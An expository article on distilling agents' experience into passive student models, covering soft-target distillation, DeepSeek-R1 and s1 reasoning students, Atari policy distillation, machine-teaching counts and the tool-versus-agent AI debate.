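# Distilling agents' experience into passive student models

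## Agents, students and the two meanings of "passive"

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. It began as a way to turn a large, slow classifier into a small one that takes little compute to run. Researchers have since applied it to agents, which are systems that choose actions, observe the results and learn from them. An agent may need millions of moves to become good at a game. Researchers can then use records of its play to train a second model that has never played the game.

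If an agent has already done the exploring, does the system that people end up using need to be an agent too? Answering this requires defining some terms, especially "passive", which has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. An agent learning the Atari game Breakout earns reward when it knocks out bricks, and training shifts its play towards the moves that led there. The same scheme works on text. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a language model called R1-Zero by sampling sixteen solutions to each question, scoring them by fixed rules (chiefly whether the final answer was right), and comparing each solution's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

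$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the sixteen solutions are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. At this stage the model has to find correct solutions itself, without being shown any. If all sixteen fail, they all get a value of 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

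A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when the ball is falling to the left, a Breakout policy might give moving the paddle left a probability of 0.9. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A trajectory is the record of one attempt, such as a full game of Breakout with its moves and scores, or one question with a written solution and its reward. Exploration means trying actions with results not yet known, to learn from them. The simplest way to explore in Atari games is to press a random button every so often.

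The standard account of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They compared training and deployment to the larva and the adult of an insect, two forms built for different work: a model in training can be huge and slow, while a model in use has to be quick. Their method relies on the fact that a classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, wrong ones included. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot, and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. The student therefore trains on the teacher's whole distribution, the "soft targets", instead of the correct label alone. To make the small probabilities count, both models compute theirs at a raised "temperature" $T$ during the transfer,

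$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for answer $i$. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the soft targets. In a stranger trial Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, a digit it had met only as a faint probability attached to other digits.

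To measure how far a student is from its teacher, researchers commonly use the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the teacher $P$ puts 0.9 on "left" and 0.1 on "right", and the student $Q$ puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). It is zero only when the two agree. It is also asymmetric, so swapping teacher and student in the formula gives about 0.51. Training on soft targets amounts to reducing the divergence with the teacher as $P$.

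Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to predict example outputs token by token. The examples might be a few thousand worked algebra solutions. People also call this distillation when a teacher wrote the examples, although the student learns only from the tokens the teacher generated, not from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible tokens.

The teacher in Hinton and colleagues' experiments learned from images that people had labelled and was not an agent. When the teacher is an agent, the student can copy it in much the same way, but the examples exist only because an agent chose which actions to try.

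### Passive in training, passive in use

In reinforcement learning research, "passive" usually describes how a system learned. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired two Atari-playing networks. The active network learned from its own play, while the passive one trained on the same data and played only when the researchers tested it. During those tests, the passive network was still an agent, choosing actions that affected the game.

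In debates about AI safety, "passive" more often describes what a system does once people are using it. A route planner that displays a route and leaves the driving to its user is passive in this sense, no matter how its makers built it.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, show that an agent can learn passively and still experiment when it is used. Their student agent learned by behaviour cloning, the supervised learning of a teacher's actions from its trajectories. The teacher was an expert program that first intervened on each variable of a small causal system to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to raise one variable as high as it could. The student ran no experiments during training. Once trained, it ran its own experiments on systems containing causal links that the researchers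 had kept out of its training data, and it earned close to the best possible reward.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of system, all of which exist.

| | Acts when used | Only returns answers when used |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from its own attempts** | The active Atari player: learned by playing, and plays | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: learned from its own scored solutions, and returns text |
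| **Learned only from others' records** | The behaviour-cloned experimenter: copied an expert's trajectories, and runs experiments | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: copied solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and returns text |

The case in question is in the bottom right cell. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned its Qwen-based students on roughly 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model and did not use reinforcement learning on the students.

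In the table, "its own attempts" describes only the later stage of R1-Zero's training, because R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a vast amount of human-written text. The columns describe how a model is deployed more than the model itself. If the distilled Qwen model were connected to a command line and allowed to run what it writes, it would move one cell to the left with no change to its weights, though it might not perform well there.

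### Three levels of activity

A system that only returns answers can work in two very different ways. The least active kind runs the input through the network once to produce an answer. The digit classifier does this, as does a Go network that outputs a move without looking ahead.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. The trace may run to thousands of tokens, as the model tries an approach, checks a step, gives up and starts again. DeepSeek-AI let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per solution and later doubled the limit. The average length grew steadily during training, although no rule rewarded length.

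Acting with tools goes further than writing a trace. When a model sends a search query, runs a program or changes a setting on a machine, it gets back information that was in neither its weights nor the question. Writing a trace adds computation but no evidence, so a model can catch an algebra mistake by rereading its work but can't learn that way whether a server is currently down.

A distilled reasoning model belongs to the middle level. It takes no actions in the world, but it does a good deal of searching in the text it generates. Its successes are therefore evidence that a student can do some tasks without tools, but not that it can do them without search.

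### Tools and agents

The dispute about whether useful AI has to act is older than reasoning models. Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. By his definition, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then reports the calculation in a form that people can use, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and displays the best one, which the user may ignore. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software either worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson competed on *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally have listed its candidate answers with their scores. He also thought that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and much safer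 than an agent.

He also answered two objections. The first was that a tool would need to gather data, and therefore to act. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can openly recommend what people should collect next. The second was that self-improving software must become an agent. He replied that one could run an improvement process for a set number of rounds and take a new tool from the end of it. The process could then be active even though the tool it produces only answers questions.

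The best-known reply is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which gives two arguments. The first is that people usually want things done, not just advice on how to do them. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and would skip the driving if they could. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows everything down. If human review takes up half the time of a trading decision, no improvement in the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. So buyers will tend to prefer agents, unless the agents are considerably worse. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, gives a recent version of this argument, that laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them.

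That argument is strong, but it is about what people will buy. A distilled student that only answers questions may have as much knowledge as its teacher even if it loses the market for delegated work.

Gwern's other argument, about intelligence, is that agents should become better even at pure prediction because they can improve their learning by choosing which examples to study, which to ask for, how long to compute, how to set up the network, and which experiment to run next. Gwern points to AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, in positions that the human games never contained. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, and does better wherever actions help, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. This holds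 only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

A toy problem from the theory of active learning, in which the learner picks its own examples, illustrates the gain. The learner must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every point below the cut-off has the label "no" and every point above it has the label "yes". A learner that receives labelled points at random needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to place the cut-off within $\varepsilon$. A learner that always asks for the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For a precision of one in a thousand, this means about ten chosen points instead of roughly a thousand random ones.

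Another learner that is given those ten labelled points, without having chosen any of them, finds the same cut-off, since it lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Choosing the points reduced the labelling needed a hundredfold, but it makes no difference to whoever uses the finished classifier. As far as Gwern's argument is about learning, then, it supports having an agent somewhere in the history of a system, but leaves open whether the finished system has to be one. The short proof does not settle that question either, because it compares the best agent with the best tool regardless of how the tool was made, so the tool could have been distilled from an agent.

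Part of the argument does concern use, however. Gwern counts as actions choosing which parts of an input to attend to, how much computation to use on a hard case, and when to consult a memory, a database or the internet. Attention is part of every pass through a modern language model, so by this definition hardly any current system is a pure tool. A reasoning trace is roughly a way of using more computation on hard cases. Only consulting outside resources requires action in the narrower sense of getting a response from the world. The cut-off example shows why such action can still be needed after training: if the cut-off moves, the ten labels are useless and somebody has to ask again.

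### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to be tested is that, for a given task, a student that learns only from an agent's records and takes no actions when used can do about as well as the agent. Agency would then be needed only while the data are being made. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a version of this claim. It treats the discovery of reasoning, which takes costly reinforcement learning, as separable from its application, which SFT can pass on. Gwern came close to the claim in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, suggesting that much of the purpose of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to produce training data for its successors. In Gwern's account, once a session reaches the right answer, developers can cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version.

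The claim would be in doubt if students regularly failed on records that were good enough for their teachers. Ostrovski and colleagues found something similar when they gave a passive network the same design as the active one and the same batches in the same order. The passive network generally failed to learn the games adequately. They suggest that interaction may not only gather data but also correct a network that extrapolates wildly about moves it has hardly seen. The cut-off example doesn't show this difficulty, because a learner has far less room for error with ten points on a line than a neural network does in a game.

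The claim may also fail for some tasks. Lampinen and colleagues built systems with new causal links in every episode, so no earlier record could contain the answer and the student had to experiment. If most valuable work is like that, the claim holds only for the minority that doesn't require experiments. The claim would also matter much less for safety, though it could still be true, if a student that only answers questions turned out to have acquired its teacher's goals along with its skill.

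A student that matches its teacher at the end of training may also fall behind as the world changes. Some agent would then have to keep collecting new records for as long as anyone relies on the student, even though the student itself has no agency.

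## Why finding a strategy costs more than copying it

In the cut-off example, a learner needs about a thousand labelled points if they arrive at random and about ten if it chooses them itself. If a teacher who already knows the cut-off picks the points, two are enough.

### Random, chosen and taught examples

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) adds a teacher to the comparison. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3. Most random labels are redundant, since a learner that has already seen a "yes" at 0.4 learns nothing from a "yes" at 0.8. Halving the interval avoids redundant labels, but the learner still has to search. The teacher knows the cut-off, so it can simply show a "no" at 0.2995 and a "yes" at 0.3005. Any student that fits both examples places the cut-off within a thousandth of its true value.

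For an error of one in a million, the random learner needs on the order of a million labels, the halving learner needs 20, and the teacher still needs two.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave this kind of count a general definition. The teaching dimension of a class of rules $C$ is the number of examples that a teacher needs for the hardest rule in the class:

$$\text{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

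Here $T(c)$ contains every list of labelled examples that fits the rule $c$ and no other rule in $C$, and $|\tau|$ is the length of a list. If the cut-off can take a thousand evenly spaced values, the teaching dimension is 2, because one example labelled "no" excludes all the lower values and one labelled "yes" excludes all the higher ones. Goldman and Kearns also required the examples to work for every student whose rule fits the data. Without that condition, teacher and student could agree in advance that a point at 0.3, whatever its label, means "the cut-off is 0.3".

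In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) calls the cut-off a toy task, with one dimension and no wrong labels. In his more realistic test, a program had to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, a learner that requested labels for the posts it was least sure of had an accuracy of 81%, against 73% for one that received random posts. The gain was much larger for a laboratory robot that chose its own experiments on yeast mutants. It cut costs a hundredfold compared with random experiments. For some classifiers, though, choosing the examples brings no improvement in the worst case.

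### A lock with a million codes

Exploration takes the most attempts when nearly all of them fail and the agent learns almost nothing from each failure. A six-digit lock that gives no feedback until all six digits are right has $10^6$ possible codes, so opening it can take a million tries, and takes about half a million on average. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, each digit takes at most ten tries, and the whole code takes at most 60. Someone who copies the right code from a recording needs one try.

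Finding a cut-off among a million possible positions takes 20 questions, because each question about the midpoint of the remaining range eliminates half the candidates. The silent lock has just as many candidates, but a wrong code eliminates only itself. The University of Washington's *lecture 17*, a set of notes on learning by queries, explains that bisection works for thresholds but that nothing beats exhaustive search for a "needle in a haystack". Choosing codes cleverly therefore doesn't help, and an agent has to try more of them unless it starts with some idea of which ones are likely.

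Reinforcement learning can run into the same difficulty when the reward comes only at the end. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test environment modelled on a combination lock, with ten possible actions at each of 100 steps. The chance of reaching the best reward by choosing actions at random is $10^{-100}$.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a milder case. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, because the player must first make a series of correct moves. A single recorded success was enough to overcome this. The agent still learned by reinforcement learning, but it began each episode from a selected state in the recording. Similarly, someone who finds the first five digits of the lock already set has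 ten options to try instead of a million.

The lock example also shows what an agent's choices add to a dataset. A record of 1,000 different random codes has a one in a thousand chance of containing the right one, and without it a student has nothing to copy. In Gwern's example of a robot arm learning to grip, a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips for a passive learner to copy. An agent that succeeds once can try variations on what worked, so successes become common in its later records.

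Language models can learn from a reward at the end because their first guesses are far better than random. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million in total. Even in that many attempts, strings of random tokens would practically never have solved a competition problem. But the model already got 15.6% of answers right at the start of training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and 77.9% by the end. A student that trains on a finished solution has an easier task still, because a solution of 5,000 tokens gives it 5,000 targets, whereas R1-Zero had to learn from one score for the whole attempt.

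Failures are harder to pass on. Suppose the student must also consider the possibility that no code opens the lock. One success is still enough to teach a working code, but if no code works, the teacher has to show all million failures, because any code left out might have been the right one. Copying can then take as many trials as the original search. Goldman and Kearns point out that a class of this form has the largest teaching dimension possible, one less than the number of rules in it.

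### What the examples assume

Both examples assume that the teacher has the right answer. A teacher that wrongly places the cut-off at 0.4 and labels its two points accordingly passes on the mistake just as efficiently. Real teachers make mistakes, though these matter less when the student is learning a method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and the student still improved a great deal.

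The student must also be able to represent the answer. Suppose the true label is "yes" only between 0.3 and 0.6, but the student can only learn rules with a single cut-off. The two examples on either side of 0.3 then lead it to wrongly label everything above 0.6 "yes", and more examples cannot fix this.

Even a student that can represent the answer may not extract it from the examples. Zhu and colleagues show this with a student that has to learn the slope of a line through zero. If the true slope is 2, the point (1, 2) teaches it perfectly to a student that uses ordinary least squares. Another student might use ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero:

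$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this student learns a slope of 1 from the same point. To teach it a slope of 2, the teacher has to show it the point (1, 4), which is not on the line. The best examples therefore depend on how the student learns. Settles similarly warns that the examples a learner chooses for itself suit that model and may be less useful to a different kind of model.

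Finally, the problem must stay the same, since a recorded code is worthless once someone has changed it.

### Adding up the costs

A fair comparison has to include what the agent spent on finding the strategy. If one agent explores and $N$ students then copy it, the total is roughly

$$\text{Total} = E + N\,(D + T + Qc)$$

where $E$ is the cost of exploration, $D$ the cost of generating data for one student, $T$ the cost of training that student, $Q$ the number of queries it answers, and $c$ the cost of each answer. Exploration is outside the bracket because it happens once.

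The following round numbers are invented. Exploration costs $1,000,000. Each student needs $20,000 of data and $10,000 of training, then answers 10 million queries at a tenth of a cent each, for another $10,000. The agent is a larger model and would cost one cent per query to use directly. The table compares copying with two alternatives: using the agent for every query, and having each student explore for itself for $1,000,000.

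| Invented figures | One deployment | A hundred deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Each small model explores for itself | $1.01 million | $101 million |
| One agent explores and answers every query | $1.10 million | $11 million |
| One agent explores and students copy it | $1.04 million | $5 million |

With a single student, exploration makes up 96% of the total cost. Exploring and then copying costs slightly more than having the small model explore, assuming the small model would succeed. With a hundred students, each student's share of the exploration cost falls to $10,000, and the total cost per student falls from $1.04 million to $50,000.

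Once the agent exists, distilling it saves money only if the student gets enough use. Making a student costs $30,000 and saves 0.9 cents per query compared with using the agent, so it pays for itself after about 3.3 million queries.

DeepSeek-AI trained six students on the same 800,000 samples, so it had to generate that data only once. If the hundred students in the invented example shared one dataset, their bill would fall from $5 million to about $3 million. The training cost assumes that students copy finished solutions. It would be higher if the teacher graded the students' own attempts, though often still lower than for reinforcement learning. Changing the problem can mean paying the whole exploration cost again.

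*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models trained to predict text. When the calculation included the teacher's training, ordinary supervised learning always needed less computation than distillation to produce an equally good model. When it left that training out, as one might if the teacher already existed, distillation often needed less. But supervised learning was possible only because the text already existed. If no existing data contains a skill, someone has to spend computation on exploration before any student can learn it.

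### Two published training costs

DeepSeek-AI reports that training R1 took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 of those hours, R1's later training took 41,000, and creating the data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. Exploring with R1-Zero therefore used about twenty times as much computing time as creating examples for other models to copy.

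The $294,000 total excludes the largest expense, the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started. That pre-training made R1-Zero's guesses good enough for reinforcement learning to work, so the total is the cost of exploring from a very favourable starting point. It also excludes salaries, DeepSeek-AI's preliminary experiments with a smaller model on other hardware, and the training of the six students, for which DeepSeek-AI gives no cost.

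The s1 training run cost very little by comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the existing model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their 1,000 traces in 26 minutes, using 16 H100 processors. That is about seven processor-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. The model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 26.7% to 50%, while its Gemini teacher scored 60%.

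Those seven hours cover only the last step. To get 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a trace and a solution for each. They removed faulty items, had two Qwen models attempt the roughly 51,000 remaining questions, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the answers so that they could discard questions that were too easy. Claude then sorted the remaining questions by subject so that the final selection would be varied. The seven hours also exclude Google's training of Gemini.

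The selection played much of the role that the teacher plays in the cut-off example. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours and gave about the same results as training on the chosen thousand. Training on a thousand examples picked at random from Gemini's traces gave only 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50% for the chosen thousand. That is a difference of only four problems, because the test has 30, but the random set also led to lower scores on the two other benchmarks that the researchers used. Selection therefore cut the processor time for training by a factor of more than fifty, although the researchers had to produce all 59,000 examples first.

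The ten-thousandfold difference between the two published figures is not a reliable measure of how much cheaper copying is than exploring, because the two runs had different starting models and s1 copied Gemini, not R1. R1 also performed better, scoring 79.8% on the same AIME problems, while s1 reached at most 56.7%, when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model had already learned to reason in pre-training, from trillions of tokens of text, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. If so, s1 was cheap largely because Qwen's developers had already paid for the pre-training.

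## Copying the policy of a game-playing agent

The student in the s1 experiment may have been able to reason before it was trained on Gemini's traces. Atari games allow a cleaner test of copying because the student can start from random weights, with no skill. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test by training new networks on records of play from agents that had learned to play ten games. The new networks never received a reward.

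### How the transfer works

Each teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that had learned one game by reinforcement learning. A DQN takes the last few frames on the screen and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. The Q-value estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

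Rusu and colleagues froze each teacher's weights and let the teacher play. It took its best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that its games varied. The researchers stored the frames and the teacher's Q-values in a memory that could hold ten hours of play. After each new hour, they trained the student with 10,000 small updates on samples from this memory. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's preferences in situations the teacher had reached, without choosing any moves itself.

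Training one student took 500 hours of the teacher's play, or about 27 million decisions. That is less than half of the play the teacher needed to learn the game, but the reduction is much smaller than in the lock example.

These students were passive only in training. In use they play the game themselves, choosing each move with one pass through the network.

### Which loss to use

Suppose the teacher's Q-values in some situation are 2.00 for moving left, 1.98 for staying put and 1.90 for moving right. Rusu and colleagues compared three ways of training a student on such values.

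One is to keep only the best action, $a^*$, and train the student to make it probable:

$$L_{\text{best}} = -\log P_S(a^*)$$

This loss treats staying put as just as wrong as moving right, although the teacher rated staying put almost as highly as moving left. Even if the gap of 0.02 is an error in the teacher's estimates, the student learns to treat moving left as the only correct action.

Another is to match all the Q-values by minimising the squared error between the teacher's values $q^T$ and the student's $q^S$:

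$$L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_a (q^T_a - q^S_a)^2$$

Here, a student can have a small loss and still play badly. A student that outputs 1.98, 2.00 and 1.90 has an error of only 0.0008, but it stays put when it should move left. A student that outputs 3.00, 2.98 and 2.90 correctly moves left, despite an error of 3. Such narrow gaps between the values of actions are common in Atari games, because an agent that makes fifteen decisions a second can usually correct a poor one straight away.

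The remaining option is to turn the teacher's Q-values into probabilities $p$, using Hinton and colleagues' formula with a temperature $\tau$, and minimise the KL divergence between them and the student's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,P_S)$$

At a temperature of 1, moving left, staying put and moving right get probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, so the student learns almost nothing from them. At 0.01, they get 0.88, 0.12 and practically zero. The student then learns that moving left is best, staying put is a reasonable second choice and moving right is a mistake.

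Hinton and colleagues used a high temperature to flatten a classifier's probabilities. Q-values need sharpening instead, because they are estimates of reward and may lie very close together. Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019) explain in *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* that when probabilities are nearly equal, a small copying error can make the wrong action the most probable. Their own teachers output action probabilities directly and needed no sharpening.

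Rusu and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found that 0.01 worked best. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's. These students have the same network design as their teachers.

| Game | Squared error | Best action only | KL divergence, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
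| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The choice of loss made little difference in Freeway but a large one in Breakout. The researchers started each test game from a position that a human expert had reached, because Atari games are so predictable that a network could otherwise score well by memorising a sequence of moves. The comparison slightly favours the KL loss, because they used the same four games to choose its settings.

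The Q*bert student outscored its teacher by half without seeing a reward, so it can't have searched for a better strategy. Rusu and colleagues suggest that distillation acts as a regulariser, smoothing out quirks the teacher picked up in training.

### Why the finished policy fits in a smaller network

The teachers had about 1.7 million parameters each. Rusu and colleagues trained students with 25%, 7% and 4% as many parameters on all ten games. The smallest had 62,000. The geometric means of the students' scores relative to the teachers' were 108%, 102% and 84% respectively.

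The averages combine very different results from individual games. In Freeway, students of all three sizes scored 103.5% of the teacher's score. In Space Invaders, the largest student scored 79% of the teacher's score, and the two smaller ones scored 49% and 21%.

Although a small network can hold the policy, earlier experiments had found that smaller DQNs play considerably worse when they learn the game by themselves. Rusu and colleagues conjecture that learning by trial and error needs a larger network than representing the finished policy does. An agent's network must be able to represent each of the many policies it goes through during training, whereas the student only has to represent the last. High rewards are also rare in an agent's early experience. When the agent finds a good sequence of moves, it has to revise its estimates quickly to take advantage of it, and a small network may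 be slow to do so.

Green and colleagues provide a partial check on this conjecture, because they trained small networks on the same ten games both by trial and error and by copying. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer reinforcement learning method than DQN. A network with a quarter of the teacher's parameters reached 88% of the teacher's score by playing and 94% by copying. A network with about 6% of the parameters reached 84% by playing and 85% by copying. Small networks therefore did not do much worse when they learned by playing than when they copied, so the conjecture may apply mainly to DQNs.

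Individual games varied much more. In Q*bert, the quarter-size network scored about 11,600 when it learned by playing and 28,600 when it copied a teacher that scored 28,400. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 4,500 by playing but only 3,400 by copying its teacher, which also scored 3,400. In both games, copying gave the student its teacher's strategy, whether that was better or worse than the one it found by playing.

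### One student for several games

Copying has a clearer advantage when one network has to play several games. Rusu and colleagues used rewards to train a DQN on three games at once, and it averaged 83.5% of the score of three separate agents. A network of the same size that copied those three agents averaged 116.9%. With ten games, the jointly trained DQN did no better than chance on most of them. They suspect that the policies interfere with one another, that rewards on different scales disrupt training, and that learning Q-values is inherently unstable. Copying avoids the differences in scale because the student trains on probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 in every game.

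Their ten-game student averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores. It did better than its teachers in Seaquest (154.7%) and Q*bert (132.9%), but much worse in Breakout (71.1%), Beamrider (55.2%) and Space Invaders (31.8%). The network was four times the size of one teacher, or 40% of the combined size of all ten. It had a separate output layer for each game, and a label selected the right one, so the network didn't have to recognise which game it was playing. Training used 34,000 hours of the teachers' play, 68 times as much as a single-game student used.

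Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, trained one network, the same size as a single teacher, to play eight games. They describe it as close to expert level on seven, which is generous, because its average score was 59% of the teacher's in Crazy Climber and 68% in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, the eighth game, it reached only 28%. The Seaquest teacher was a poor player, and Parisotto and colleagues suggest that a weak policy may be hard to copy. That explanation is doubtful, because Rusu and colleagues' students beat a DQN teacher at Seaquest in every case where they report a score.

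Parisotto and colleagues also used a larger network, trained on 13 games, as the starting point for learning new ones by reinforcement learning. After three million frames of Breakout, it scored 216, compared with 29 for a network that started from random weights. They credit this to Pong, one of the 13 games, in which the player also hits a ball with a paddle. Pretraining hurt performance on Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the 13. After ten million frames, the pretrained network scored 23 and the randomly initialized one scored 34.

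### Who should play during training?

In *Actor-Mimic*, the student plays while it learns, and it trains on the teacher's action probabilities for each situation it reaches. Its own actions determine what it sees, so it no longer learns passively, but it doesn't have to discover the right actions itself because the teacher provides them each time.

Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared letting the teacher choose the moves with letting the student choose them. They used 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, each a 20-by-20 maze with walls, rewards and penalties. The teachers had learned by reinforcement learning, and the student stored its policy in a table with separate entries for each situation. On average, the student matched the teacher's score in about a third as many training steps when it chose the moves itself. Visiting situations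 equally often took about ten times as many steps as letting the student choose.

A skilled teacher keeps to a few good routes, so a student trained only on the teacher's games has little guidance when it leaves them, as a half-trained student soon does. The advantage of letting the student play during training disappeared as the teacher's moves became more random, because a more random teacher visits more of the maze. Training on the teacher's games did better only at getting the student to agree with the teacher on the teacher's own routes.

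The result also holds for neural networks, though less strongly. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) trained students with about a quarter of their teachers' parameters. On 11 Atari games, students reached 86% of the teacher's score when they learned from games the teacher played, and 94% when they learned from games they played themselves. On four tasks with simulated robot bodies, students reached 99% with either method.

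### Why the usual update can go round in circles

Letting the student play creates a mathematical problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the student's parameters, $\tau$ now for a trajectory, and $\ell(\tau,\theta)$ for the student's total disagreement with the teacher along it. The natural loss is the average disagreement over trajectories that the student itself produces. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(\tau,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\tau,\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(\tau,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)]$$

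The gradient has two terms because changing $\theta$ changes both how much the student disagrees with the teacher in each situation and which situations the student gets into. The usual update includes only the effect on disagreement. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in general, this update is not the gradient of any other loss either.

Following a gradient is like always walking downhill on a fixed landscape, which can never lead back to the starting point. An update that is not a gradient lacks this guarantee, so it may lead the student back to where it began. This does no harm if the student only copies the teacher and has a separate table entry for each situation, because each correction then moves it towards the teacher, and how often it visits a situation affects only how fast it learns.

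Once the student also learns from rewards, it may never settle. Czarnecki and colleagues show this with a tiny game in which a player goes left or right twice and receives these rewards:

| | Then left | Then right |
|---|---|---|
| **First left** | −1 | −2 |
| **First right** | 0 | −3 |

After a first move to the right, the teacher prefers to go right again. The student can't tell the two second-move situations apart, so it goes left with the same probability in both.

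Suppose the student usually starts by going left. It rarely encounters the teacher's preference, and the rewards train it to go left on the second move. But once it goes left second, starting right gives a higher reward (0 instead of −1), so it learns to start right. Now it constantly encounters the teacher's preference, which trains it to go right second. That makes starting right worse (−3 instead of −2), so the student returns to starting left, and the cycle repeats.

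Czarnecki and colleagues restore the missing term by penalizing the student for disagreeing with the teacher in the situation that each move leads to. The update is then a true gradient and the cycling stops. In this game, however, the corrected student settles on going right twice, which agrees with the teacher but earns the lowest reward available. Czarnecki and colleagues note that researchers often mask the original problem by shrinking the updates over time or stopping training early. They leave open how much the problem matters for large neural networks.

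### Combining a teacher with rewards

Despite this risk, there is a good reason to add rewards: a student that only copies has no means of correcting its teacher's mistakes. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the student play and earn rewards, and added a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T, \pi_S)$$

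Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. The weight $\lambda_k$ falls towards zero during training, which also removes the source of the cycling.

The test used 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, scored so that 100 is human level. A small teacher scored 39.7, and a large network that learned without a teacher scored 51.9. With the penalty held constant, a large student got stuck at about 41, close to its teacher. When the penalty faded to zero over the first two billion frames, the student reached 60.8.

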